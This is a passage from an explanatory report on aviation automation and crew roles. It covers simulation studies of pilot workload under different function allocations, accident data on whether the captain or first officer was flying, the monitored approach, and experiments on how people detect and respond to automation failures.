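| Allocation | How the pilot manages the flight path | Mismatched functions | Mean pilot actions per flight |
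|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Monitors the computer, which receives the controller's instructions directly | Vertical profile, waypoints, communication with air traffic control | 543 |
| Mostly automated | Receives the instructions and programs them into the computer | Vertical profile, waypoints | 544 |
| Mixed | Sets altitude and speed targets while the computer steers along the route | Waypoints | 902 |
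| Mostly manual | Sets heading, altitude and speed targets | None | 773 |

Even under the mostly manual allocation, the pilot leaves the autopilot to move the controls. The highly automated allocation was a proposal, and no airline was using it at the time.

Each average covers 30 flights, ten scenarios flown in each of three styles. The scenarios were a normal descent and three versions each of a late clearance, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. An opportunistic pilot reacts only to immediate needs, a tactical pilot scans the instruments at regular intervals, and a strategic pilot also looks ahead for problems. In these runs the pilot could do up to 50 things at once, which in practice meant no limit. The averages therefore measure what the work demanded, and a real pilot might not have managed all of it.

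#### Why the mixed allocation demanded the most

The number of mismatched functions falls from three to zero down the table, but the number of actions doesn't fall with it. The mixed allocation has only one mismatch but the most work. Its pilot has to set altitudes and speeds and select autopilot modes, much like the pilot in the mostly manual allocation, and also has to check that the computer is steering to the right waypoints, as in the mostly automated one.

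The two halves of the job also depend on each other. How steeply an aircraft has to descend depends on how far it still has to travel, so a pilot who manages the descent must track the route that the computer is flying. Johnson warns designers to be careful about giving such closely connected functions to different agents.

The two most automated allocations show how a machine can take over a function without saving the pilot any work. In the mostly automated allocation, the pilot receives each clearance from the controller, while in the highly automated one, the computer receives it and the pilot has to confirm that the right data arrived. The two differed by 0.3 actions per flight.

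#### A change in the kind of work

Automation mostly replaced the pilot's direct work with monitoring, which made up nearly all of the pilot's work in the two most automated allocations. The other two had substantial amounts of monitoring, interaction with the automation and direct work such as extending the flaps.

The effect on the total is less clear. Both highly and mostly automated flights required significantly fewer actions than mixed ones, but not significantly fewer than mostly manual ones. The actions added up to about 27 minutes on a highly automated flight and 40 minutes on a mixed one, the only significant difference in time between any two allocations. A normal flight lasted about 28 minutes, so the pilot in the mixed allocation often had to do several things at once.

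Johnson concluded that automation had changed the nature of the workload without reducing it. The results support the first claim better than the second. The highly automated pilot performed about 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one. The counts varied widely within each allocation, partly because they combined three styles of monitoring, so the test may have missed a real reduction.

Johnson cites a 1989 survey by the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener, in which more than half of the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. Pilots in Wiener's research blamed the need to reprogram the flight management computer. This supports the claim that automation brings new work, but does not show that mismatches cause it.

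#### Why monitoring went first

The researchers then limited the pilot to seven actions at a time in some runs and three in others. When a new action would have exceeded the limit, the program delayed or interrupted the actions with the lowest priority. These were mostly monitoring actions, so a busy pilot cut back on checking first. Monitoring fell especially sharply in the two most automated allocations, where it made up most of the job. With a limit of three, pilots in the mixed and mostly manual allocations also put off some other work.

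This result follows from the researchers' assumptions, so it shouldn't be treated as a discovery about pilots. They gave monitoring a low priority and defined the opportunistic pilot as one who makes only the most essential checks. In the simulation, this pilot dropped all the monitoring that came from mismatches, even when there was time for it. Both assumptions are plausible, because a pilot who forgets the flaps will soon notice, whereas a missed check has no effect unless something is wrong. The simulation estimates how much checking a design would lose if pilots do behave this way.

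#### Fewer mismatches did not always mean better flying

In the simulation, giving tasks back to the pilot to remove mismatches helped in some conditions and hurt in others. After a late clearance to descend, the aircraft was more than 400 feet off its planned path for an average of 621 and 650 seconds in the two most automated allocations, compared with about 435 seconds in the other two. With an unexpected tailwind, the order reversed. The computer adjusted the path continuously, while the pilot did so only at intervals.

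The result for the late clearance also depends on the model's assumption that the pilot wouldn't notice and override the computer's programmed limit on how fast the aircraft could descend. A pilot who knew the computer better might have done as well as the pilots who set the descent themselves.

### Moving responsibility between air and ground

The Los Angeles simulation changed who performed the tasks but kept the same basic assumptions about who was responsible. Ijtsma and colleagues varied both. They simulated three aircraft, each with its own crew, arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under a single air traffic controller. One aircraft came from the west and two came from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the two streams merged before landing.

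The researchers divided the work into eight blocks, including control of speed, planning of the descent and handling of unusual situations. They defined five ways to divide these blocks between the crews and the controller. One gave the controller all eight, and another gave them all to the crews. The other three gave the crews three, four or five blocks, starting with direct control of the aircraft. The researchers applied the five divisions separately to authority and responsibility, which produced 25 combinations. In five of these, the same side had both authority and responsibility for every block. In the two most extreme, one side had authority over all eight blocks and the other had responsibility for them.

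Some of these combinations are deliberately unrealistic, since no controller sets an aircraft's flaps, but they help separate the effects of doing a task from the effects of being accountable for it. As the crews received more authority, they had more direct work and the controller had less. Monitoring appeared only where authority and responsibility were divided differently. Ijtsma and colleagues concluded that the total demand on each agent depended more on responsibility than on authority.

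The mismatch rule alone doesn't lead to this conclusion. It adds one action for each task an agent performs and one for each task the agent is accountable for but another performs, so swapping the two divisions leaves every agent's total unchanged. Any extra weight for responsibility must come from details of the simulated traffic, which Ijtsma and colleagues do not specify. A designer has a simpler reason to pay attention to responsibility. If the law makes the pilot accountable for everything, the pilot's total under the rule is the same however the designer distributes the tasks.

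Air and ground exchanged information for the work itself most often when they shared the tasks fairly evenly, because each side then depended on values that the other had set. If one side did everything, it already had the information. The exchanges needed for monitoring instead rose and fell with the mismatches. Dividing the work evenly can therefore require a lot of communication, even if each side is accountable for exactly what it does.

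Totals can also hide short periods of overload. In one combination, the crews controlled their speed but the controller was responsible for it. The controller's workload peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy bursts of monitoring began at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds. A controller whose average workload is manageable could still be too busy to make a check when it is needed.

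### How far the results depend on the model

The mostly manual allocation has no mismatches in the Los Angeles table only because Johnson treated a certified autopilot as both performing and being responsible for the basic control of heading, vertical speed and airspeed. Under section 91.3, the pilot remains responsible for all three. Counting them as mismatches would raise the totals for the four allocations from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 5, 4 and 3, leaving their order unchanged.

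There is a practical case for Johnson's choice. The simulation updated the aircraft's guidance 20 times a second, and no pilot could check every update. Certification is also a good reason to check a function less often. The choice doesn't affect the averages for pilot actions, because the model already included the pilot's monitoring of heading, altitude and airspeed, though not as the result of a mismatch.

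The simulated people are also much simpler than real ones. Those at Schiphol acted immediately and never made mistakes, and the program created a perfect check whenever it found a mismatch. The researchers designed it this way to find problems that would remain even with flawless operators. But because they built the link between mismatches and monitoring into the simulation, the results can't confirm that link. The simulation can still calculate where the monitoring falls, when it accumulates and how much information it needs.

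The pilot in the Los Angeles simulation could run out of capacity, but kept the same style for the whole flight and always resumed an interrupted task correctly. The simulation also counted each action as one unit of work, whether it was a glance at the altitude or a change to the route. A glance is less demanding, so two flights with the same number of actions could feel very different.

Neither simulation included a second pilot as a separate agent. The first had a single pilot, and the second treated each crew as one unit. A real crew could divide the extra checks but would also have to coordinate them, which adds teamwork. The simulations can't show whether a second pilot would relieve the first or add to the work.

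Neither project compared its workload figures with those of real crews. In the Los Angeles simulation, the model of the autopilot's behaviour had the best human evidence behind it, which came from earlier studies with people in the simulator. The researchers judged their measures by whether the model reproduced problems already described in the literature. This is a reasonable first test but a weak one, because the same literature had shaped many of the model's assumptions. Johnson recommended a comparison with simulator studies or real operations as the next step.

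*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) presents the project's eight measures, including the mismatch between responsibility and authority. It explains that researchers could also take these measurements in realistic simulators with human pilots or on real flights, but its own demonstration again uses a computer simulation of a descent. A direct test would have crews fly the four allocations while researchers recorded what the crews checked. If the rule describes what crews do as well as what they are obliged to do, they should check a function more when a machine takes it over.

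### Designs that need less watching

If responsibility has to stay with the pilot, a designer can still change what the machine does or how much checking it needs. Woods preferred to change what the machine does. He wanted programs to help people make decisions, for instance by warning them about side effects or a missing requirement in their plan, instead of giving them a finished solution. The person then makes the decision and is accountable for it, so that task has no mismatch.

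Pritchett's proposals mostly take the second approach. She wants machines to report what they are doing and why, and to signal when they need help as they approach their limits. The 747 already does this for one condition. If the aircraft gets 10 knots too fast on a computer-managed descent, the computer displays "DRAG REQUIRED" and the pilot extends the speed brakes, so the pilot doesn't have to watch constantly for that problem. But the message doesn't cover other conditions, and in the late-descent flights the simulated pilot still overlooked the computer's limit on its rate of descent. Pilots can safely check less only if the machine reliably detects when it needs help.

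She also suggested giving automation some of the dull work, such as routine radio calls. But this might not reduce the pilot's work, since automating the receipt of clearances in the Los Angeles simulation replaced radio work with an equal amount of confirming. Routine calls may be better candidates for automation than clearances to descend, because a mistake in a routine call is less likely to put the aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilot can therefore more safely leave routine calls unchecked.

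## Who catches errors in a two-pilot crew?

Airlines put two pilots on the flight deck partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Accident records suggest that this checking works worst when the captain is flying. The captain then has to lead the crew while flying the aircraft, and the first officer, who is junior and often less experienced, has to notice the captain's errors and speak up. Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Command and Control*, consider this arrangement unusual. Ship captains and military commanders, for example, often supervise while someone else works the controls.

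### How often the captain is flying when things go wrong

Captains and first officers usually alternate flights, so each flies about half of them. If it made no difference who was flying, captains would also be flying in about half of all accidents.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a very different split in *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994). The review covered 37 events between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The captain was flying in 30 of them. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, the chance of the captain flying in 30 or more would have been about 1 in 10,000.

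Of the 302 errors the Board identified in these accidents, 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the error that went unnoticed or unchallenged was one the Board had named as a cause of the accident. The captain was flying in most of the accidents, but the Board drew no conclusion from this because the first officer was flying in only seven, too few to compare how crews performed under the two arrangements.

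Florian Jentsch and colleagues found a smaller imbalance in 1999, when they examined 221 reports of incidents at US airlines. The captain was flying in 142 of them, or 64%. Captains lost track of the situation more often and made more tactical errors when they were flying than when they were monitoring.

The largest study is *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (2024), by Tom Becker, an airline pilot, and Peter Ayton, a decision researcher. They searched a worldwide database for events from 2000 to 2020 in which the pilots' actions could have played a part, such as runway overruns and losses of control, and found 2,293. The available reports let them work out who was flying in 841 of these.

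| Type of event | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull loss (aircraft destroyed or beyond repair) | 163 | 41 | 79.9% |
| Serious incident | 394 | 184 | 68.2% |
| Incident | 40 | 19 | 67.8% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71.0% |

Binomial tests against the 50/50 split expected by chance gave p < .001 for all events together, for hull losses and for serious incidents, and p = .009 for incidents. The captain's share was above 65% in every region, lowest for airlines based in North America and highest for those based in South America and the Caribbean.

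The events with the captain flying killed 4,079 people, and those with the first officer flying killed 1,239. Becker and Ayton report this difference as statistically significant too, but their test treats each death as a separate event, even though a single crash can kill hundreds. The number of fatal events is a safer measure, and it was 72 with the captain flying and 18 with the first officer flying. The average number of deaths per fatal event did not differ significantly between the two groups.

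The captain's share also rose over the 21 years (Kendall's tau = 0.46, p = .003, where a tau of 1 would mean it rose every year). By 2000, crew resource management training had been compulsory for five years, so Becker and Ayton conclude that training has not solved the problem. That may be right, but the captain's share would also rise if all flights became safer and those flown by first officers improved faster.

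### Do captains fly the harder flights?

A captain may choose to fly when the weather is bad, and some airlines or authorities require the captain to fly in low visibility or at difficult airports such as Aspen and Funchal. Captains may also take over from a first officer once a landing starts to go wrong. For either reason, the captain would be flying in more than half of accidents even if captains flew as safely as first officers.

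The NTSB tried to allow for this by excluding 22 accidents in which circumstances might have favoured having the captain at the controls. These included accidents in bad weather, those in which the captain took over, and those with a critical error during taxiing, when the captain usually steers. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. This is good evidence that hard conditions don't fully explain the pattern, although 15 accidents are too few to show how large the remaining effect is.

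Becker and Ayton checked how often each pilot flies by looking at aircraft collisions with birds or other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying. The first officer was flying in 16 of the 30 collisions they could classify and the captain in 14. That fits an even split, but a sample this small would also fit captains flying as many as 66% of flights. And even if captains fly half of all flights, they could fly most of the difficult ones.

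A comparison within the hull losses is more informative. Among those the crew could have prevented, the captain was flying in 149 and the first officer in 30. Among those the crew could not have prevented, the captain was flying in nine and the first officer in ten. If captains were flying on the more dangerous occasions, they would probably have been flying in most of the second group too. But that group contains only 19 accidents. Also, where a report gave no verdict on preventability, Becker judged it himself from the same report that identified the pilot flying. An independent examiner agreed with all his preventability judgements in a sample of 32 events.

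How takeovers are counted affects the numbers more. In 110 of the 841 events, control changed hands or both pilots used their controls at once, and in 94 of these the first officer had originally been flying. Becker and Ayton counted nearly all of the 110 as captain flying, which gave 597 events with the captain flying and 244 with the first officer flying. When they instead counted all 110 as first officer flying, the totals were 490 and 351. The captain's share fell from 71% to 58%, but the difference between captains and first officers was still significant.

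This helps to explain the main contrary finding. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, covers 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010, using data Boss first published in 2012. The captain was recorded as the pilot flying in 22 (45%) of the 49 accidents for which they had this information. They recorded the pilot who was supposed to be flying, even if the captain had taken over. They also included 16 accidents in which investigators did not cite the pilots' performance, and there is little reason to expect an effect in those.

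With 49 accidents, the margin of error runs from about 31% to 60%, so the result is hard to reconcile with Becker and Ayton's 71% but consistent with the 58% they found when they counted takeovers against the first officer. Harry Orlady's 1982 study of 245 incidents had mixed results. Take-off problems were more common when the captain was flying, and landing incidents when the first officer was.

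The effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. The sample may also exaggerate the imbalance. Nobody knows who was flying in the other 1,452 events that Becker and Ayton selected, and investigators may be more likely to report who was flying when it was the captain.

### What the monitoring pilot looks at

Accident reports rarely show where the pilots were looking, but simulator studies can. In *How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments*, Behrend and Dehais (2020) fitted eye-trackers to 62 pilots from one airline. Half flew the approach and half monitored it, and captains and first officers were split equally between the roles. Each participant was paired with a pilot of the other rank who was working with the researchers and had been asked to stay neutral and let the participant take the initiative.

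On the approach to Munich, the air traffic controller reported a tailwind within the aircraft's limit of 10 knots. But from 700 feet, the navigation display showed a stronger wind that put the tailwind over the limit. The pilots could land or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). Just under half decided to go around, nearly all of them in the last 200 feet.

Between 200 feet and the decision, the monitoring pilots directed about 23% of their eye fixations at the wind, compared with 6% for the pilots flying. Yet they took about nine seconds after passing 200 feet to decide, while the pilots flying took about six. Video recordings suggest this was partly because most monitoring pilots read out the wind before calling for a go-around, perhaps hoping that the pilot flying would act on it.

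When monitoring, captains called for significantly more go-arounds than first officers did. Among the pilots flying, the difference between ranks was not significant, although captains called off more landings overall. It is therefore hard to tell whether first officers held back because they were monitoring a captain or because they were generally less inclined to go around.

A go-around was also not clearly the right answer. The controller's figure was within limits, and some pilots said afterwards that it was the one that legally counted. The experiment measured how willing pilots were to stop a doubtful landing, not how many errors they caught. It does show that a pilot can look at the important information more and still act later.

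A second pilot's monitoring is most useful when the two pilots look at different things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. Each crew flew four segments, with and without the autopilot, and the pilots swapped roles. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time on the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, fell from 213 seconds to 48. The monitoring pilot could have compensated by watching it more, but also watched it less, for 40 seconds instead of 59. Both pilots spent more time on the display that shows the aircraft's heading and route.

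Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring may be cases of parallel monitoring, in which both pilots watch one instrument and neglect another. The study measured where the pilots looked but did not measure what they missed, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, urging the monitoring pilot to pay more attention will not help much unless the two pilots also divide the instruments between them.

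In *Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution*, Dehais, Behrend and colleagues (2017) gave 12 crews an unexpected go-around in a simulator. Two thirds of the crews made errors, including serious departures from the intended path, and they did not always detect these departures when they cross-checked.

### Workload, expertise or status?

Beveridge and colleagues screened 673 studies of how role assignment affects flight safety and kept 18. Sixteen of those found a significant relationship between who was flying and how the crew performed. *Role Playing*, a Flight Safety Foundation article (Werfelman, 2018), describes the three explanations Beveridge's team proposed.

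One is workload. Flying takes up attention that a captain needs to keep track of the situation and make decisions. In an early NASA simulator experiment cited by the NTSB, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring.

Another is expertise. Captains and first officers make errors at similar rates, but captains detect more of them. When the captain flies, the less experienced pilot has to do the monitoring and judge whether a risky-looking approach is still acceptable.

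The third is status. A first officer may assume that the captain knows best or worry about a future promotion, and even a captain's silence can end a challenge. In a 2022 case from Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 16 Effective Monitoring*, the captain of a Boeing 777 had trouble controlling the airspeed after take-off. An inexperienced first officer asked a tentative question, got no answer and did not ask again. The aircraft then descended through cloud from 2,100 feet. The captain responded only when the ground-proximity system sounded "PULL UP", and began climbing again from 748 feet.

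All three explanations fit that case. The captain may have been too busy to hear the question, and the first officer may have been unsure that anything was wrong or reluctant to press the point. Accident records often leave the same ambiguity. The NTSB could not tell whether monitoring pilots had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and kept quiet.

In the NTSB accidents, 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors (55%) went unchallenged, compared with 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as a missed callout or checklist (15%). Nearly all the tactical errors were the captain's, and a typical one was continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. A first officer may feel that questioning such a decision challenges the captain's authority in a way that mentioning a forgotten switch does not. But tactical errors are also harder to recognise, and there is no single moment when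 a failure to act clearly becomes an error. The pattern is therefore consistent with explanations based on either status or expertise.

Some evidence points more directly to a social barrier. Beveridge and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which monitoring pilots were more assertive about an external threat than about a colleague's mistake. In *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, Becker (2024) surveyed pilots and found that status still discouraged them from intervening. But pilots in general were also reluctant to take control from a colleague, so rank can't be the whole explanation. Becker and Ayton's accident data only partly support the status explanation. Among the hull losses, poor teamwork was more common when the captain was flying, but across all events it was not.

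Researchers could separate the explanations by having a captain make deliberate errors in a simulator and recording the first officer's gaze and speech. If the first officer never looks at the relevant instrument, the problem is attention. If the first officer looks but says afterwards that they didn't recognise the error, the problem is expertise. If they recognised it and said nothing, it is more likely that status inhibited them.

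The researchers could also pair two experienced captains, with only one in command, to remove most of the difference in expertise while keeping the difference in authority. They could vary the workload without changing anyone's rank by having crews fly some approaches by hand and others with the autopilot. If the effect disappeared with the autopilot on, workload would be the best explanation. If it persisted even between two captains, expertise could not be the main cause.

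### Letting the first officer fly

An airline can act before this debate is settled. If the first officer flies and the captain monitors, the captain has more attention to spare, the more experienced pilot checks for errors, and any challenge comes from the senior pilot. Jentsch and colleagues suggested that captains consider letting first officers fly while the captains concentrate on the overall situation. A 2004 report on teamwork in high-risk settings advised captains to hand over the controls when the workload is high.

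In 55 of the events Becker and Ayton studied, the crew announced a change of control. In 52 of those, the captain took over from the first officer. Captains may feel that they should be flying because they are responsible for the flight.

The monitored approach includes a planned handover of control. As SKYbrary's *Monitored Approach* defines it, one pilot manages the flight, makes the decisions and monitors the instruments during the approach, while the other flies by instruments. In one version, the first officer flies and the captain monitors. As the aircraft nears the ground, the captain looks for the runway. If the captain can see it and decides to land, the captain takes the controls and the first officer monitors. Otherwise, the first officer, still flying by instruments, carries out the go-around.

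In the NTSB accidents, captains who were flying an approach often failed to abandon it. To abandon an approach, a flying captain has to stop carrying out one plan and start another. A monitored approach addresses this weakness by having the first officer fly, ready to go around, while the captain decides whether to continue.

In the pilots' forum post *Sell me the Monitored Approach*, a supporter defines the monitored approach as a swap of tasks that either pilot can lead, whatever their rank, in any weather. According to *Monitored Approach*, many airlines in practice use it only in poor visibility or low cloud, and North American operators have tended to take rank into account. A major European airline went further and by 1992 required the first officer to fly from the start of the descent to the decision altitude, whoever had been flying before.

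The evidence that the monitored approach method prevents accidents is mostly indirect. In a 2000 statement quoted in the forum thread *Pilot-in-charge "monitored approach" new thread*, the NTSB argued that the method makes monitoring more effective because captains find it easier to correct first officers than the other way round. *Monitored Approach*, a campaign poster, cites a continuing study of more than 100 approach and landing events between 1990 and 2015, all involving at least one problem that the method is meant to address. The study makes the method plausible but does not show how many of the events it would have prevented. To find out, researchers would need to compare accident or error rates on monitored and conventional approaches in similar conditions.

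The possible benefit comes with drawbacks. The procedure adds a change of control close to the ground. Becker and Ayton also warn that captains who never fly could lose their flying skills, although captains still make the landing in this version of the monitored approach. Some airlines worry that first officers are too inexperienced to fly in difficult conditions. Beveridge, quoted by PsyPost, replies that supervising another pilot arguably takes even more skilled judgement, so an airline that doesn't trust its first officers to fly should not rely on them to monitor a captain either.

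Becker and Ayton propose a more radical change. Airlines would train both pilots to command, and the two would alternate command as well as flying duties. The pilot in command would always monitor while the other flew, so both would fly regularly. This would reduce the differences in expertise and status between them, though nobody has yet shown that it would reduce accidents.

### What carries over to a machine

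Status is the barrier least likely to affect a machine. In the Boeing 777, the first officer had asked only a tentative question, while the ground-proximity system gave a blunt command. Status should also matter less when a pilot corrects the automation, because a pilot can disconnect an autopilot without offending anyone.

Workload and expertise, by contrast, don't depend on rank. Someone who does a demanding task while supervising a machine is in much the same position as a captain who flies and commands at once. A person who has to check a machine's calculations without fully understanding them resembles a new first officer monitoring an experienced captain.

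Handing the flying to an autopilot partly resembles a monitored approach, because the captain has more attention for the larger picture and need not hesitate to correct it. But an ordinary autopilot will carry out a bad instruction, whereas a first officer at the controls can question the captain's plan. The arrangement also loses much of its advantage if the captain doesn't know the autopilot well enough to recognise its errors.

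Parallel monitoring may also occur when people watch automation, since Jarvis found it when the autopilot was flying. Adding a person to watch a machine gives little extra protection if that person looks only where everyone else is looking.

Airline procedures prepare pilots differently for a machine's errors than for a colleague's. Becker and Ayton note that in certain critical phases with the autopilot on, the pilot flying must keep hands and feet lightly on the controls, ready to take over at once. The monitoring pilot has no matching duty when the pilot flying is flying by hand. Becker and Ayton want researchers to test whether such a duty would help.

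## How well do people check automation that works for them?

When an autopilot flies the aircraft, the pilot leads and has to check what the autopilot does. This check can fail in three ways. Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot to descend to 8,000 feet, but it then switches to a mode that will not level off there. The pilot may never look at the mode display, or may look at it without noticing the change. A pilot who does notice may still do nothing, perhaps because the autopilot has been right on every other flight. The aircraft descends through 8,000 feet in all three cases, but a rule to look at the display more often would help only the pilot who did not look.

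### Not looking

NASA's incident-reporting system was already classifying some incidents under "complacency" in the 1970s, but nobody had measured how complacency affected performance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In four half-hour sessions, participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied.

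*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. A malfunction moved a pointer away from the middle of its gauge, and the person had ten seconds to press a key before the fault corrected itself. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, which left two or seven for the person. After 40 minutes, the group with varying reliability was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the routine missed, while the group with constant reliability stayed well below that. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

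In the 1993 experiments, people detected the failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They could therefore monitor the gauges, but mostly stopped when they had other work. This suggests they were not looking, although the researchers recorded key presses rather than where people looked.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people would miss the same events without any automation. Eighty students tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed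 0.18.

Researchers call such misses omission errors. They are one form of automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of doing one's own search. The aid announced 94% of events. The students estimated on average that it announced only about 81%, yet they still relied on it for most of the searching.

Airline pilots also neglect some displays, even in an aircraft they fly for a living. In a study outlined by Mumaw (2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour trip in a 747-400 simulator. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and built events into the flight to test their monitoring. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the displays of the autopilot's modes. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself.

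This makes some sense, because speed and altitude show what the aircraft is doing. But they show a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to follow it, while the mode display can show it before then.

### Looking without noticing

Some of the 747 pilots looked at a mode display but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do. Gaps in their knowledge of the more complex modes contributed, as did displays that showed little of what the automation was doing. Eye-tracking alone can't detect this failure. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can fixate on an indication without understanding it, and can know about something without fixating on it. The paper recommends adding other measures, such as the pilots' own reports or their control inputs.

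In a more recent experiment, described in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 people aged 19 to 35, without pilot training, to play an intelligence analyst on a surveillance aircraft flown by an automated pilot. The analyst had to find and classify armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels, and the aircraft was damaged whenever it flew within range of an enemy's weapons. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to set new waypoints to steer the aircraft around the enemy's range. In the other, the automated pilot avoided those areas itself. Participants did the task with few ships and with many.

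The avoidance function worked by adjusting the automated pilot's commands as little as possible:

minimise ‖*u* − *û*‖² subject to d*h*<sub>i</sub>/dt ≥ −α(*h*<sub>i</sub>) for every enemy ship i

Here *û* is the command the automated pilot would otherwise give, and *u* is the one it gives instead. *h*<sub>i</sub> is positive outside the weapons range of ship i and zero at its edge, and α limits how fast the aircraft may approach that edge. Since α(0) is zero, *h*<sub>i</sub> can't fall further once the aircraft reaches the edge, so the aircraft stays out. With many moving ships, though, there may be no command that satisfies every condition. When that happened, the automated pilot gave no warning and flew on into the danger zone.

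The function greatly reduced damage when there were many ships, but it made missions longer. In the runs where it failed, the aircraft suffered damage unless the analyst noticed and took over, and several analysts did not. Failures were most likely when there were many ships, which is when the analyst had the least attention to spare.

Participants looked at the operator's station just as much with the avoidance function as without it. But its screen also showed the ships they had to classify, so they could have been looking at it without following the aircraft's path. With many ships, 70.3% of participants passed a question about the situation when they had to steer around the zones themselves, compared with 44.4% when the automated pilot did this. The researchers asked a different question in each condition, the first about how many red targets had appeared and the second about which quarter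 of the search area had the fewest ships. The lower score could mean that participants were less aware of the situation with the automated pilot, but the second question may also have been harder.

### Failures without a display

Pilots can also notice a failure by feel. On many aircraft the autopilot moves the control column as it steers (called back-driven controls), but on many newer aircraft the controls stay still. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the moving column helps pilots notice failures.

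Twenty professional pilots, nearly all captains or first officers, flew a full-motion simulator at Delft University of Technology. It simulated a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft, with back-driven controls added. The researchers told the pilots that the purpose was to judge the simulation's realism, and asked them to talk aloud as if to a co-pilot. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. Four other flights, two of them with a different fault, made the pattern harder to recognise.

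In one problem, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. A gauge showed the loss early. An aircraft flown by hand began to roll and yaw, while the autopilot turned the control column to the right to hold the heading. In the other problem, ice built up and weakened the elevator, the surface on the tail that controls pitch, so the nose tended to rise. No display indicated this. The autopilot kept the nose down by pushing the column forward until, after 92 seconds, it could go no further. The aircraft then stalled unless the pilot acted.

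| Problem | Average detection time on autopilot | Average detection time by hand | Most common first cue on autopilot | Most common first cue by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20 pilots) | Motion of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds | Movement of the column (12 of 20) | Nose rising, so that the pilot had to keep trimming it down (20 of 20) |

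For the engine failure, flying by hand made no difference to the average detection time. The pilots felt the aircraft roll when flying by hand, and had more attention for the gauges on autopilot. For the icing, there was no gauge to look at. The eight-second difference in average detection time just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the late detections are more worrying than the average. On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two seem to have corrected the rising nose without realising it.

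Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot dealt with the icing, only two did not notice the icing until the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not hold the column. Pilots holding the column noticed the icing 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots apparently chose whether to hold it, so part of the difference may come from more alert pilots being more likely to do so. The aircraft was also unfamiliar to most of them. Even so, keeping a hand on the moving column is an easy precaution, and some of the pilots' employers already recommended keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet.

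### Noticing without acting

Clear cases of people recognising an automation error and letting it stand are hard to find. The closest example is Skitka's study of students. On six events, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted. Researchers call following such a recommendation a commission error, the other form of automation bias. The students made this error on an average of 3.92 of the six events, and only one student avoided it every time. But we can't tell from a key press whether a student saw the contradicting gauge and discounted it or never looked at it.

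In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. In the scenarios, the pilots could miss a problem that the automation had not announced, or act on a false automated cue. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports checking an engine warning against the other instruments may therefore be mistaken, so interviews are a poor way to tell whether pilots failed to look at the instruments or looked and ignored what they saw.

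Even a pilot who wants to act may not know what to do. After the icing flights at Delft, pilots often blamed a jammed elevator, a trim system fault or shifting cargo, and only six named ice as a plausible cause. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) gave ten Airbus A330 crews a harder problem. On a simulated Atlantic crossing, the aircraft leaked 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second while the computers that normally manage the fuel had also failed. The crews had to work out by themselves whether the aircraft was losing fuel or only the automation that tracked it had failed. Crews with better technical knowledge and a suitable level of trust in the automation tended to perform better. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the study had only ten crews and no comparison group.

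### What happens as automation does more

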